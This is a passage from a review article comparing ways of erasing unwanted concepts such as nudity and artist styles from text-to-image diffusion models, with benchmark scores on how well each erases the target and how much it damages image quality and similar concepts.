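*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) also compared negative prompts, SLD and ESD, and found that all of them had trouble reducing nudity beyond a certain point. It suggests that this is because all three aim for the same negatively guided prediction. If so, training the model to produce that prediction cannot remove the limit.

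### The cost in image quality

The usual measure of image quality is FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. Lower is better. For 30,000 ordinary captions, the original model scored about 14.5. SLD scored between 15.8 and 18.8 across its settings, though Gandikota and colleagues got worse results when they ran it themselves, with 18.7 at the medium setting and 25.3 at the maximum. ESD-u scored 13.7 with $\eta = 1$ and 17.3 with $\eta = 3$. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that ESD-u beat the original model at $\eta = 1$ because the photographs contain no nudity. Despite SLD's worse FID, people judged its images to be as good as or better than the original model's in about 63% of cases.

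Neither paper reports FID for the negative prompt. Schramowski and colleagues object that a negative prompt always changes the image a great deal, and that users could no longer use negative prompts for their own purposes. A service could put its own terms before the user's, but they didn't test how well that works.

ESD's stronger settings harm other content. With "nudity" erased, a classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects fell by 7% with $\eta = 1$, by 14% with $\eta = 3$ and by 34% with $\eta = 10$. Gandikota and colleagues also made ten ESD-u models, each with one object erased, such as a church or a French horn. On average, a classifier recognized the erased object in 12.6% of images and the other nine objects in 63.2%, both down from 78.2%. Of the erased objects, it still recognized churches most often, in 54.2% of images, because the model had often removed only details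 such as crosses.

UCE did much better on the same ten objects, with 2.6% for the erased object and 79.8% for the others. It could also erase 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality (an FID of 15.1), but erasing 500 severely degraded the images (an FID of 72.4). The object tests included neither SLD nor a negative prompt, and the artist tests compared UCE only with methods that fine-tune the model. It would have been interesting to test a negative prompt on the 100 artists, since it has to fit all the names into one piece of text.

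### Newer benchmarks without the simple baseline

Later benchmarks examine damage to other concepts more closely. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts and tests how erasing one affects its neighbors, such as whether a model can still draw a tiger after "cat" is erased. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the requested concept, in percent. Receler, MACE and AdvUnlearn are newer erasure methods that also change or add to the model's weights.

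| Method | Objects: erased | Objects: similar | Artists: erased | Artists: similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

UCE preserved similar concepts best but was the least effective at removing the target concept. Receler was the most effective, but the model then drew similar artists recognizably only a third as often as before. Even when the right object still appeared, its quality was worse. Eleven people compared pairs of images of concepts that erasure was not supposed to affect, and they mostly preferred the original model's images. Setting the methods to preserve similar concepts helped those concepts, but the erased one then began to return.

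These results weaken the ESD paper's case against negative prompts, which rested partly on the damage they do to other artists' styles. ESD also damages the styles of artists similar to the erased one, lowering their recognition from 69.0% to 40.3%. EraseBench includes neither negative prompts nor SLD, so it doesn't show whether they would do better or worse.

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out negative prompts. With plain prompts for ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and dogs, the concept appeared in 96.1% of the original model's images, 26.5% of ESD's, 18.5% of UCE's and 15.0% of Receler's. UCE removed the concepts more often than ESD, the reverse of their order on EraseBench, so the ranking of the erasure methods also depends on the concepts and the test.

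Both benchmarks still use Stable Diffusion, and EraseBench's reference results come from version 1.4. Research on newer models such as FLUX mostly compares erasure methods with each other. *GEM* (2026) tests against ESD, UCE and three other methods, chosen because their code was available and worked on this type of model, and none of the five is a negative prompt. The method in *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) needs no training, but the paper's main comparison on FLUX is with ESD, UCE and other erasure methods, and further methods that act during generation appear only in an appendix. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the models to which researchers have adapted each method. In that list, SLD has versions for the first two generations of Stable Diffusion but not for the third or for FLUX,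 whereas ESD and UCE both have versions for FLUX.

This neglect may have a technical reason. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out that most erasure methods were developed for models that use standard guidance. A negative prompt depends on that guidance even more directly because it replaces a term in the guidance formula, so it cannot be used with a model that generates images without that term.

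Many erasure methods still use negative guidance in training. *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that many later methods reuse ESD's loss, *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD as a baseline, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains toward the same negatively guided target as ESD. A negative prompt would therefore be a natural control for these methods, because it would separate the benefit of the guidance from the benefit of training it into the weights.

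### Who can switch the guidance off

The main argument for changing the weights, which has little to do with these scores, is that anyone who holds the model can remove negative prompts and SLD, just as they can remove guardrails on a language model. The first version of Stable Diffusion had a similarly removable filter that withheld explicit images, and users soon shared instructions for disabling it. Schramowski and colleagues found a public website generating images that the filter would have blocked. An erased model has no such setting to remove, and Gandikota and colleagues say it is therefore safe to distribute.

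However, researchers have also recovered erased concepts from models with changed weights, as Weng and colleagues and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) describe.

Erasure has an advantage for open weights, because recovering a concept takes more effort than deleting a line of code. This advantage disappears for a company that offers image generation only through an interface, so it can choose a method by results, cost and convenience. A negative prompt adds no computation to each generation and takes seconds to change, SLD needs three predictions per step instead of two, and ESD needs a training run for each new concept. Evidence from Stable Diffusion 1.4 suggests that SLD at a strong setting would be a good choice against offensive images. For a named artist, ESD-x beat both forms of guidance, but searching prompts for the name would be a simpler first step.
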